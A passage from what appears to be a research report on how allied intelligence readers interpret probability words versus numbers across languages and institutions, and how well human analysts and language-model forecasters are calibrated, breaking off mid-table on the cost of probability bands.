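Most participants were online volunteers who had nothing to lose by answering carelessly. An official deciding whether to reroute oil tankers would probably read more carefully, could telephone the analyst, and would have the rest of the report for context. The method also requires everyone to give a number. Some officials may act sensibly on "unlikely" without ever thinking of it as a percentage, and a measure of overlap can't detect that.

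*Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments, with 481 and 624 participants, that partly test whether professionals read probabilities differently from lay readers. The first included 41 intelligence analysts. Most lay readers preferred numbers, while the analysts were about equally split, but a majority of both groups thought numbers more informative. Participants gave their best estimates and limits for "likely" and "unlikely" separately, with other tasks in between. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the lay readers gave incoherent answers. Experience seems to help, but 41 analysts are too few to establish by how much.

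Both groups also confused likelihood with analytic confidence. A low-confidence rating should widen a reader's range for the port without moving its centre, but the rating moved the centre more than it changed the width. An agency that attaches "low confidence" to 0.42 to warn about thin sources may therefore be changing the probability its ally infers.

### The agencies' case for words

The agencies defend words as more honest than numbers, which the UK government worries would make judgements look too precise. A 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate similarly stated that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". In 2015 the DIA, which had once experimented with percentages, told its staff that it "does not condone" using them to express likelihood. The British also think a fixed vocabulary helps writers by discouraging sentences such as "Y might happen", which hint at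 a judgement without making one.

In two experiments in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, participants more often used words for uncertainty that came from gaps in their own knowledge, and numbers for uncertainty about frequencies. The difference shrank greatly in a third experiment, which held precision constant between the two formats. Participants seem to have mostly wanted to be vague, which is also possible with a number such as "about 40%".

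In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) directly tested the agencies' fear that numbers create an illusion of rigour. If they do, officials who read numbers should support risky actions more readily and see less need for further information. The participants were 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers at about the rank of colonel, and 3,017 online volunteers. In the first experiment, participants judged proposals such as a raid to free hostages in Syria. Half read the probabilities as words and half as percentages.

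Numbers did not produce the feared increase in support for action. Among the 199 officials who considered only the hostage raid, average support for it on a seven-point scale was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers. Support for waiting to gather more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Among the 208 officials who judged three different proposals, numbers lowered average support by only 0.10 points, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Among the online volunteers, the drop was 0.45 points.

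Part of this caution may come from how the researchers translated words into numbers. They converted "likely" to 65% and "very likely" to 80%, so officials who read numbers could work out that the chance of finding the hostages in the compound and bringing them out alive was 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%. The British analysts in the study by Ho and colleagues put the same words at 74% and 83%, which gives about 61%. If the officials understood the words as those analysts did, the ones who read words thought they were judging a better plan. Friedman and colleagues do not settle why numbers made people more cautious, but say it could reflect either closer attention to risk or a dislike of acting on figures.

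Newer evidence points the other way. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) found that people valued uncertain options with medium or high chances less when those chances were given in words rather than numbers. This held even for people who had translated the words correctly. The researchers attribute the effect to a dislike of ambiguity and conclude that managers should use numbers. But the result also fits one version of the agencies' worry, that a precise figure makes a gamble more attractive than a vague one does. People in a laboratory can trust the stated chance because it is correct, but an intelligence estimate may not deserve the same trust.

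The agencies can also draw some support from *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. In its experiment, about 2,300 people read messages that described a statistic's uncertainty in numbers, in words or not at all. When the uncertainty concerned the present, people rated the statistic's uncertainty at an average of 4.54 with words, 3.70 with numbers and 3.72 with no mention of uncertainty, so describing the uncertainty in numbers did not make the statistic seem more uncertain than leaving it out. The pattern was similar but weaker for statements about the future.

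Friedman and colleagues did find that using numbers can make people's estimates less accurate. In their second experiment, participants gave the probability of 35 statements about world affairs, either as percentages or by choosing from seven phrases. The officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases, and the gap was 11% for the online volunteers. Percentages led people to more extreme estimates, with the officials' averaging 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points when they used phrases. Converting the phrases to numbers in a different way reduced the officials' gap to 6%, and the better half of the participants showed no significant gap. Friedman and colleagues expect that training could correct most of the problem.

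### When the source already has a number

The British argument for words is that analysts usually have no quantitative data from which to derive a figure, and that giving one would mislead readers into thinking they do. Analysts using a language model usually still lack such data, but the model produces a figure, and replacing it with a word discards information. The word also doesn't correct an overconfident model. If a model gives 0.97 where 0.80 would be right, "almost certain" repeats the error in a form that is harder to score.

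The second claim could apply more strongly to a machine than to a human analyst, because readers may assume that software calculated 0.42 from measurements. The evidence from Friedman and colleagues doesn't settle this. In the hostage scenario, both groups read that the analysts stressed that their judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. No one in the experiment saw a machine's number without such a warning, so an agency that relies on this result should keep the warning with the number.

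Rounding addresses much of the remaining concern about using numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial in which a Canadian intelligence unit put tenths beside its probability words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first because they thought numbers, especially percentages, might look like scientific measurements. They grew used to the practice, and the head of the trial reported that it drew more attention to the judgements themselves.

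The Brier score shows how little rounding costs. If the true probability of an event is *p* and a reader believes *q*, the reader's expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)². The second term is the price of the wrong belief. Suppose that 0.42 is right for the port:

| What the reader receives | What the reader believes | Added Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| "about 40%" | 0.40 | 0.0004 |
| "unlikely", at the average reading in the Wintle experiment | 0.29 | 0.0169 |
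| "realistic possibility", at the Dutch median | 0.60 | 0.0324 |

The losses from the two words are roughly 40 and 80 times the loss from rounding. These figures assume typical readings of the words, so many readers would do better or worse, and all the losses would change if the model's estimate were wrong. But an agency worried about false precision can remove most of it by writing "about 40%", with almost no loss to the reader.

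### The gist and the figure

A reader can remember "about 40%" and still not understand what it means. Fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of how people draw meaning from complex information, distinguishes the gist of a message, its basic meaning, from the verbatim detail. *Communicating Meaning in the Intelligence Enterprise* applies the theory to intelligence reports and recommends giving policymakers both, because they can misinterpret exact details without context. For the port, the gist might be that closure is a little less likely than not, but that the risk is too large to leave out of plans for the next three months. The figure, about 40% within 90 days, would come after it.

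A gist relates the probability to the decision. The NATO experiment tested a different use of words, in which each word only named a band of probability that readers could already see. Asking people to recover a percentage can't show whether a gist helps.

A phrase like "too large to leave out of plans" also takes the writer closer to giving advice, which intelligence agencies are supposed to avoid. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that probability words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the reverse. Readers can at least see that "too large to leave out of plans" is a recommendation and disagree with it, but they may not notice the recommendation implied by "unlikely" or "realistic possibility".

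Writers may exploit this latitude. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2024) reports two experiments in which some people knew an estimate and had to pass it to others. Senders used words strategically when they wanted to persuade. An American analyst can correctly describe a 58% chance as "likely" and leave readers thinking it is near 73%, the average that Wintle and colleagues measured. If the analyst also has to print the 58%, readers can see that the chance is only slightly better than even.

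Using numbers instead of words can raise or lower a source's credibility. Collins and Mandel found that forecasters who gave an event a low probability kept more credibility with a number if the event happened, but did better with words if it did not. For high probabilities, the format made no difference. An agency that wants to protect its reputation therefore has no simple reason to prefer either format.

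Numbers have a stronger advantage over words when several people have to pass an estimate along. Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) had people retell messages from official documents on subjects such as politics and public health, and found that numbers were more likely than words to be passed on accurately. Allies also have to combine estimates. If the port has a 0.42 chance of closing, and there is a 0.5 chance that a fuel convoy would be inside when it did, the chance of a trapped convoy is 0.21. Someone who has only "unlikely" and "roughly even chance" must guess. In four experiments in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, people averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities more accurately and consistently with single figures than with words. The result held for intelligence analysts too.

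## Surveys across languages, countries and institutions

Most experiments on probability words test English terms on native speakers, so they do not cover every reason an ally might misread "unlikely". A translator may have replaced the word with one that covers a different range of probabilities. An officer who reads the English text as a second language may be guessing at the word's strength. The officer's institution may also define the term differently, as NATO does with Britain's "highly likely". These causes need different remedies, since a better glossary corrects the translator's choice but does not help a Norwegian officer who reads the English original.

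### Climate terms in 24 countries

The largest comparison of countries comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has its own probability scale and publishes its reports in six languages. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested the panel's terms on 25 samples of lay readers in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, and the pattern was much the same in all samples. The researchers credit collaborators in Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland, Turkey and the Netherlands, among others, so the results cover many of NATO's languages. If readers in all these languages make the same main error, a table that converts terms between languages will not remove it.

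Some readers saw a numerical range beside each term. This "didn't cure the problem but it did help", co-author Michael Smithson said in *Does language impact climate scepticism?*, an article from the Australian National University. Negative phrases such as "unlikely" made the drift worse. Smithson attributes this to people using negative wording to soften bad news, such as calling a cruel person "not very kind", which leaves readers unsure how to take it. An official who reads that a port is "unlikely" to close could also suspect that the wording softens bad news.

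The researchers urged the panel to print the percentage with every such phrase, as Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net. In a note to a 2016 IPCC meeting in Oslo, Budescu (2016) added that authors should be free to narrow the range when the evidence allows. If "likely" covers 60 to 85% by default, for example, an author could write "likely (65–75%)". Besides defining the word, the range would show the author's own uncertainty, but only if readers knew that authors could change it.

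### When the translated word covers a different range

The Chinese edition of the IPCC's 2007 report translated "unlikely", which the panel defines as below 33%, with a phrase that means "impossible" (*bù kěnéng*). Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation?*, showed the phrase to 84 Chinese psychology students, and 51% took it to mean a probability of zero. If a 30% chance that the port would close had been described as "unlikely" and translated this way, about half of these students would have thought the port was certain to stay open.

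Harris and colleagues replaced the phrase with a better one (*bù dà kěnéng*) and compared the Chinese students with 110 British ones. Both groups gave a single best number for each of seven terms, without context or a scale to consult. For the six terms other than "about as likely as not", the Chinese answers were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, and the British answers 32 points away. The median Chinese reading of "likely", which the panel defines as above 66%, was 50%, the same as for "about as likely as not". Only 6% of the Chinese students and 37% of the British students put all seven terms in the panel's order.

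When the researchers repeated the survey with 80 people in a London park and 105 in a park in Jinan, the gap narrowed. The Chinese answers were 19 points from 50% and the British ones 24, and the difference was only borderline significant after adjusting for age, sex and education. But the Chinese median for "likely" was again 50%. British answers varied more than Chinese ones on the terms for the lowest probabilities, perhaps because some people misread the English. One woman in London was overheard saying she would give "exceptionally unlikely" a high number because "exceptionally" sounded positive.

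More careful translation might not solve the problem with the Chinese term for "likely". Harris and colleagues cite earlier work in which Chinese speakers used *kěnéng*, the panel's term, for probabilities from 20 to 95%, and had fewer probability phrases to choose from than English speakers. No one in the survey read both versions, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from the wording and how much from differences between the readers.

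Milczarski, Borkowska and Białek (2025), in *No evidence of risk aversion or foreign language effects*, asked the same 229 Polish adults to put numbers to 29 phrases in both English and Polish. All of them rated their English at 5 or more out of 10. Four independent translators supplied the Polish versions. The numbers differed between the languages for 13 phrases, some higher in English and others higher in Polish, and the average difference was 2 points. The table gives five of the phrases.

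| English phrase | Polish phrase | Average for the English | Average for the Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| certain | pewne | 79% | 94% |
| very likely | bardzo prawdopodobne | 82% | 87% |
| expected | oczekiwane | 77% | 68% |
| likely | prawdopodobnie | 68% | 70% |
| possible | możliwe | 59% | 54% |

"Certain" may have scored low in English because the word can also mean "some", as in "a certain risk". Individual words can therefore be misread even when the average difference is small, so an agency would need to check each term on its own scale. For example, "possible" is the official English for the Danish "muligt" (40 to 60%), but these readers put the English word near the top of that range. Calling a 0.42 chance of closure "possible" would make it look probable to them.

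Milczarski and colleagues also tested whether the language affects decisions. They offered 281 other people, mostly students, a choice between 15 zloty, about the price of a small latte, and a gamble for a larger prize. The gamble was also worth 15 zloty on average, and the chance of winning was described in words. Whether the offer was in Polish or English had no significant effect on how many people gambled. The stakes were too low for the result to tell us much about a decision to reroute tankers, but it gives no reason to think that small differences in translation change what people do.

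### When the reader's first language is not English

Accountants face the same problem as intelligence allies, because firms in many countries apply shared international standards that use words such as "probable" and "virtually certain". *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions* (Doupnik and Richter, 2003) compared American accountants reading the English terms, German-speaking accountants reading the same English terms, and German-speaking accountants reading German translations. Any difference between the first two groups must come from the readers, since the words are identical, while any difference between the two German-speaking groups must come mainly from the words.

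Americans interpreted "virtually certain" as a 91.75% probability on average. German speakers interpreted the same English phrase as 86.24%, but its German translation, *so gut wie sicher*, as 91.87%, almost the same as the Americans' figure. An ally therefore could not avoid such misreadings by always sending the English text. The German speakers who agreed to answer in English were probably more comfortable with the language than those who did not reply, so the gap could be larger among German accountants in general.

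Differences between the groups of readers affected more of the terms than differences due to translation did. American and German accountants disagreed about "expected" and both of its German translations, and about "not probable" and *nicht wahrscheinlich*. In a follow-up that placed the words in accounting contexts, Doupnik and Richter found the Germans more conservative in most cases, including for "probable". Conservative accountants are slow to record gains and quick to record losses. If the German readings followed that habit, the probability they assigned to a word would depend on whether it described a gain or a loss, and no fixed conversion between countries could correct for the difference.

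*Bilingual Decision Making* (Brooks, 2015) compared 34 native English speakers at the University of Arizona, nearly all first-year composition students, with 146 people learning English there. The learners' first languages were mainly Arabic, Portuguese, Spanish and Mandarin. The table shows average readings of isolated words, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Word | Native speakers | Learners |
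|---|---|---|
| very unlikely | 12% (13) | 14% (19) |
| unlikely | 14% (13) | 21% (17) |
| possible | 52% (21) | 57% (19) |
| likely | 69% (20) | 64% (19) |

The learners put "unlikely" about 6 points nearer to 50% than the native speakers did, and "likely" about 5 points nearer, as one would expect from people unsure how strong a word is. These gaps are small, and language students probably know English less well than an officer who has worked for years in a NATO headquarters. The Dutch analysts and cadets whose median for "remote chance" was 30% are more like the allied intelligence staff who would read these probabilities. No British group did the same task, so it is impossible to tell how much of the Dutch group's error came from reading in a second language.

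### When the reader's institution uses the word differently

No experiment has shown whether a NATO officer who reads "highly likely" in a British report applies NATO's higher range for the term. Indirect evidence suggests that official scales only weakly influence their own readers, since British analysts in a study by Ho and colleagues mostly kept closer to the American scale than to their own. If allied officers are similar, differences between the official scales matter less than the published ranges suggest, except when someone looks up the term.

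Institutions can also interpret the same undefined words differently. Wark gave the same questionnaire to 240 US intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the White House, State Department and Pentagon, none of whom had an official scale to follow. The policy officers tended to give lower probabilities. For "highly likely", their most frequent answer was 80% and the analysts' was 90%. For "probably" the answers were 70% and 75%, and for "undoubtedly" 90% and 100%. An analyst who wrote "highly likely" would thus tend to sound more confident to other analysts than to the officials meant to act on the report.

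The two groups agreed on several other terms, including "almost certainly" at 90%. For "serious possibility", the phrase that had embarrassed Kent, the policy officers' most common answer was 70% and the other group's was 60%. Only about half of each group came within 10 points of its own most common answer. Both groups most often put "unlikely" at 20%, which is now the bottom of ODNI's range for the word. An official who still reads it that way would put the risk to the port at less than half of what the model calculated. Wark's survey was informal and the answers were mostly in steps of ten, so a five-point difference may mean little. It also pooled the policy offices, so the Pentagon's readers cannot be compared with the State Department's.

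In one survey, about two dozen NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports put numbers to probability words in sentences. They agreed about some words and differed widely on others, according to the summary of *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018), which credits the exercise to Kent. The well-known chart of their answers does not give the officers' nationalities, so the differences could be between countries or only between individuals.

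Isaksen and McNaught, in *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence*, interviewed eight analysts and ten senior Norwegian users of military intelligence, most of them brigadiers or above. All ten users had served in NATO or coalition operations. Most preferred to receive likelihood in words, but the interviews did not make clear how far they connected the words with the percentages on the official scale. A shared table would be of little help to a commander who likes "even chance" but does not think of it as 40 to 60%.

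The officers and analysts found uncertainty hard to define, and none could give a concrete example of having classified or weighed it. The officers complained that they could not see how analysts reached a confidence rating. Several also thought analysts supplied too many facts and were reluctant to forecast. Given enough time, most wanted several scenarios, each with its own likelihood and confidence, whereas military planning normally covers the most likely enemy action and the most dangerous one.

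Everyone interviewed wanted to know whether more collection and analysis would reduce the uncertainty enough to change a decision. No probability word conveys that. A 0.42 chance that the port will close might justify delaying a decision if a satellite will pass overhead tomorrow, but not if every available source has already reported. Isaksen and McNaught note that Friedman and Zeckhauser proposed using analytic confidence to convey this, which would give the rating a meaning that does not depend on any country's list of criteria.

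The researchers interviewed few people and chose them on their own judgement. Isaksen worked at the Norwegian Defence University College, so some officers may have been speaking to a colleague. The interviews are useful evidence of what senior readers want, but they do not measure how those readers interpret a particular term.

### The size of each effect beside ordinary disagreement

Readers in the same country disagree so much that a difference between countries can be hard to notice. Misreading *p* as *q* adds (*p* − *q*)² to the Brier score. Averaged over many readers, the added score equals the squared gap between *p* and the average reading, which reflects a shift shared by the group, plus the variance of individual readings around that average.

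| Source of error | Example | Size in points | Added Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated word | "very likely" in Polish and in English, same readers | 5 | 0.003 |
| Translated word | "certain" in Polish and in English, same readers | 15 | 0.024 |
| Second-language reader | "virtually certain", German and American accountants | 5.5 | 0.003 |
| Second-language reader | "likely", learners and native speakers in Arizona | 5 | 0.002 |
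| Different official scale | British "highly likely" (midpoint 85%) read by NATO's scale (midpoint 95%) | 10 | 0.010 |
| Scatter within one group | "likely", native speakers in Arizona | 20 | 0.040 |
| Scatter within one group | "likely", the volunteers of Wintle and colleagues | 13 | 0.017 |

In most of these cases, the scatter adds far more error than the shift. If the Arizona answers followed a bell curve, two native speakers chosen at random would differ over "likely" by about 23 points on average, and a native speaker and a learner by about 22, so the reader's first language would make no visible difference to a single conversation. The shift was larger in China, where the median of 50% for "likely" was at least 16 points below the panel's range. That adds 0.026 or more to the squared error, although part of the shift may be a drift towards 50% that occurs in every country.

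The row for official scales is calculated from the printed ranges and applies only to a reader who uses the wrong table. That reader makes the same 10-point error in every report, whereas differences between individual readers partly cancel out when several officers discuss a paper. An agency can correct the 10-point error just by printing its own range or converting the term, but it can remedy the differences between readers only by stating the probability as a number.

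Some of the scatter is probably noise from the task. The published effect size for "likely" in the Polish experiment implies that the gap between one person's English and Polish answers had a standard deviation of about 17 points, though the average gap was only 1. Many people evidently did not give the same word the same value twice within one session. They answered with a slider that did not show the number they had chosen. An official making a real decision, such as how to protect a port, might answer more consistently, and errors from translation and mismatched scales would then make up a larger share of the total.

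### Allied officers reading each other's reports

No published study appears to have given intelligence officers from one ally an actual assessment from another and compared their interpretations with what the author meant. The closest evidence comes from Ho and colleagues, who found that probability ranges built from Canadian analysts' use of phrases fit British analysts' interpretations well. This is encouraging for two closely linked services that both work in English, but the analysts judged phrases rather than reports.

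Other allies have to rely on multi-country surveys of students, accountants, park visitors and other members of the public, most of whom had never used an official scale. None of these surveys tested the Norwegian or Danish terms with the agencies' own percentages beside them. They also don't show how readers in different countries understand "moderate confidence", which agencies define differently.

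An experiment could separate the causes using existing materials. Denmark and Norway publish their assessments in both their own language and English. Researchers could give the Danish edition to one group of Danish officers, and the English edition to a second Danish group and a group of British officers. Differences between the Danish groups would show the effect of the translation, and differences between the two groups reading English would show the effect of the reader. Printing NATO's scale in half of the copies would show whether officers use a table when they have one. To test the case of the port, the researchers would also need the figure the author had in mind, which published assessments don't include.

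## Scored forecasts by analysts and by language models

An estimate that reaches an ally unchanged is useful only if it was good to begin with. Checking this requires recording a source's probabilities and scoring them once the outcomes are known. Public scores exist for one Canadian intelligence unit, for about 1,900 national security officials who took surveys, and for AI systems that enter forecasting tournaments. Estimates of 90% have proved correct at a different rate in each case.

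### A Canadian unit that kept score

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat between March 2005 and December 2011. Their unit appears to be the one behind the trial of tenths that Wintle and colleagues describe. The internal versions of its reports gave forecasts a probability out of ten, which the finished reports left out. Two outside experts judged the outcomes and agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both coded.

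The average Brier score was 0.074, against 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. Mandel and Barnes split it into three parts:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The first part, 0.240, is the score for giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. The second is the improvement from the analysts' discrimination, which offsets 76% of the first. The third is the penalty for poor calibration, the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the events happened. Its square root gives a typical gap of about 13 percentage points.

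Most of that gap came from underconfidence. Events that the analysts called likely happened even more often than their numbers implied, and events they called unlikely happened even less often. The bias was larger for harder questions and for those that mattered more to policymakers, although people usually become more overconfident as questions get harder. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are cautious because they have to defend their judgements to managers and sceptical readers. A correction fitted to the record removed almost two thirds of the gap, so an ally who knew the record could have drawn firmer conclusions than the analysts did.

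The analysts put no number on 16% of their forecasts, using words such as "could" or "might" instead, and about a fifth of the numbered forecasts had no clear outcome. Mandel and Barnes recalculated the score with the vague forecasts counted as 50%, which raised it only to 0.097. Counting the unclear outcomes as partly true, partly false or unknown gave 0.090. The good result therefore doesn't depend on leaving these forecasts out. But the analysts rarely used probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, so their record is weak evidence of how well they would have judged a 42% risk to a port.

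A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and scored the 2,013 whose probability words could be converted into numbers. The scored forecasts were again very well calibrated, though underconfident.

### Overconfident officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found the opposite bias in 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were studying at the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College, the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School or the US National War College between 2015 and 2023. Each person estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

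Statements the officials rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011, were much better calibrated. About 75% of the events they rated 80% likely happened, while only 55% of the officials' 80% statements were true.

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, worse than if they had answered 50% every time. They could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better by making every answer less certain. Officials who first spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not.

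Officials were still overconfident when they used words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. All nineteen cohorts were overconfident, and Americans were only slightly more so than the rest. The survey did not record any other nationality, so it can't show whether Norwegian officers, for example, need a different correction from Italian ones.

The wording of a question also affected the answers. Friedman asked half of the participants one version of a question and half its mirror image, such as whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, or the reverse. The two average probabilities should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. If officials answered the same way about the port, those asked whether it would close might say 47%, while those asked whether it would stay open might say 63%, implying a 37% chance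 of closure. An agency that compares its estimate with an ally's should therefore check that both answered the same version of the question.

The surveys measured quick intuitions, mostly about facts. The 2,546 forecasts among them were even more overconfident. The Canadian forecasts were finished work, reviewed by managers, on subjects the analysts had chosen. Friedman suggests that an agency's procedures may check, and even overcorrect, the overconfidence of its staff. American results are mixed. Friedman reports that one analysis of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation found overconfidence that later lessened, and that another of 99 forecasts found poor calibration overall, with errors in both directions.

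An ally could not use the same rule to correct the Canadian unit's probabilities and the surveyed officials'. The correction curve that Mandel and Barnes fitted raises the unit's 90% to about 99%, but the officials were right 57% of the time when they said 90%.

### Language models against human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems' forecasts and compares them with those of a group of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. ForecastBench generates "dataset" questions automatically from sources such as economic statistics and ACLED, a database of armed conflicts. It takes "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

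In October 2025, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, trailed superforecasters with a Brier score of 0.101 to their 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. Models had already overtaken the public, whose median forecast fell from second place to 22nd in a year. The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026.

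In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them into a single probability.

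Metaculus, a forecasting website, makes a more direct comparison because its professional forecasters and AI "bots" answer the same new questions. It scores a team of the top ten bots against a team of ten professionals. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability for it. Zero is a tie, and a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The scores below come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column is exact only if every question is yes-or-no.

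| Season | Bot team's average score | Shortfall in probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The difference in the summer of 2026 was far too small to be significant. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot, but professionals held six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots also held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's open competition in August 2026. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

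Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a financial interest in the result, but some of its objections are sound. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, mostly alone and with few updates, although teams do better than individuals. The newest models have answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so the comparison depends on statistical estimates of how hard each question was. The institute acknowledges that this method grows less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

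These objections don't apply to the Metaculus result, because its professional forecasters answered in the same season as the bots and could discuss each question with one another. Together, the two sets of results are good evidence that the best AI systems now forecast public questions about as well as the best people.

Good Judgment's point about copying matters more to intelligence agencies. ForecastBench gave some models the current market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A system can earn an excellent score by copying the market price without adding any information. Few intelligence questions have a market. If there were one for the port, a model might return the market's 42% as its own forecast, and an ally who was also watching the market would count the same information twice.

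### Keeping the answers out of the model

A language model trained on text written after an event may have learned the outcome, and its score would then measure recall rather than forecasting skill. ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid this by asking only about events that have not happened yet. Because scoring has to wait for outcomes, a system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only 50 days after it enters. Metaculus also hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It chooses the bot team by results on questions that the professionals did not answer, so that a bot cannot be selected because of lucky forecasts on the same questions that decide the match.

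Backtesting is faster than waiting for outcomes. Researchers ask the model about events that happened after its training data ended, and let it search only for documents from before each outcome. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters in a backtest on ForecastBench questions, with a Brier score of 0.108 against their 0.111. Later information can still get through when a search engine misdates a page, and the researchers found such leaks in 1.65% of their search results. They also ran a live test against prediction markets, but its 64 questions were too few to show whether the system or the markets forecast better.

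Intelligence agencies know the outcomes of many of their old assessments, but these make a poor test for a new language model because its training data probably includes news reports of many of those outcomes. For example, asking a model trained in 2026 whether Kabul would fall in 2021 doesn't test its forecasting. For a fair test, an agency has to use questions whose outcomes have stayed secret, or ask the model about future events and wait for the outcomes.

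### Calibration behind the overall scores

A system that matches the superforecasters' overall score may not be as well calibrated. Both tournaments rank forecasters by scores that combine calibration with discrimination, so an agency can't tell from the ranking how often events happen when a system gives them an 80% chance. A good score does limit how poor the calibration can be, but the limit is too loose to be useful. In the Canadian formula, the calibration penalty can't exceed the total score, so a Brier score of 0.06 allows a typical gap of up to 24 percentage points between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies.

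ForecastBench also converts its scores into an index from 0 to 100%. Epoch AI explains that 50% on this index corresponds to an uninformed guess and 100% to perfect forecasting. An index of 76% does not mean that a system is right 76% of the time, so the figure should never appear beside a forecast as though it were a confidence rating.

Metaculus applied a fixed mathematical adjustment to its bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, which improved their Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Such an adjustment can't improve discrimination, so the gain must come from better calibration. It equals the Canadian analysts' calibration penalty, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points between the stated probability and how often the event happened. The 2026 bots are much more accurate overall, but that doesn't show how much of the improvement was in calibration,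 and an adjustment fitted to the 2025 bots might make the 2026 bots' forecasts worse.

Short tournaments have too few questions to show whether a particular probability is reliable. In the spring 2026 season, analysed in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), the professional and bot teams answered the same 63 yes-or-no questions. If forecasts were spread evenly over ten levels of probability, each level would have about six. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the share of 80% forecasts that came true would then typically differ from 80% by 16 points, by chance alone. With 100 forecasts at that level, the typical difference would be 4 points. Measures that pool all the levels need fewer questions, but an ally who wants to know what one figure means needs hundreds of outcomes. Tests on factual questions with known answers are one way to get them.

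### The cost of a band

If an event has true probability *p* and the reported probability is *q*, the score is (1 − *q*)² when the event happens and *q*² when it doesn't. The average score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)². The second term is the penalty used earlier for misread words.

Suppose an American analyst reports a probability of 0.42 as "unlikely" and the reader assumes the middle of the band, 0.325. If 0.42 is correct, this adds 0.095², or about 0.009, to the expected score. The score would be 0.244 even without this error, because the event is uncertain, so using the band makes it about 4% worse.

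If estimates are spread evenly over a band of width *w*, the average loss from replacing them with its midpoint is *w*²/12. That comes to 0.0052 for the American "unlikely", which is 25 points wide, and 0.0075 for NATO's, which is 30. For estimates spread evenly over a whole scale, the average loss is 0.0033 on the American scale and 0.0053 on NATO's. Converting a machine estimate directly into NATO's terms thus loses about 60% more on average than converting it into American ones.

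This assumes that the original figure was right. If a model gave 0.42 and the true probability was 0.33, rounding to 0.325 would improve the estimate. Bands could therefore protect readers from false precision, as the agencies hope. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people in the Good Judgment Project made on 380 questions. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band and measured how much the Brier score worsened on each question.

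| Forecasters | Average Brier score | ODNI's seven bands | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
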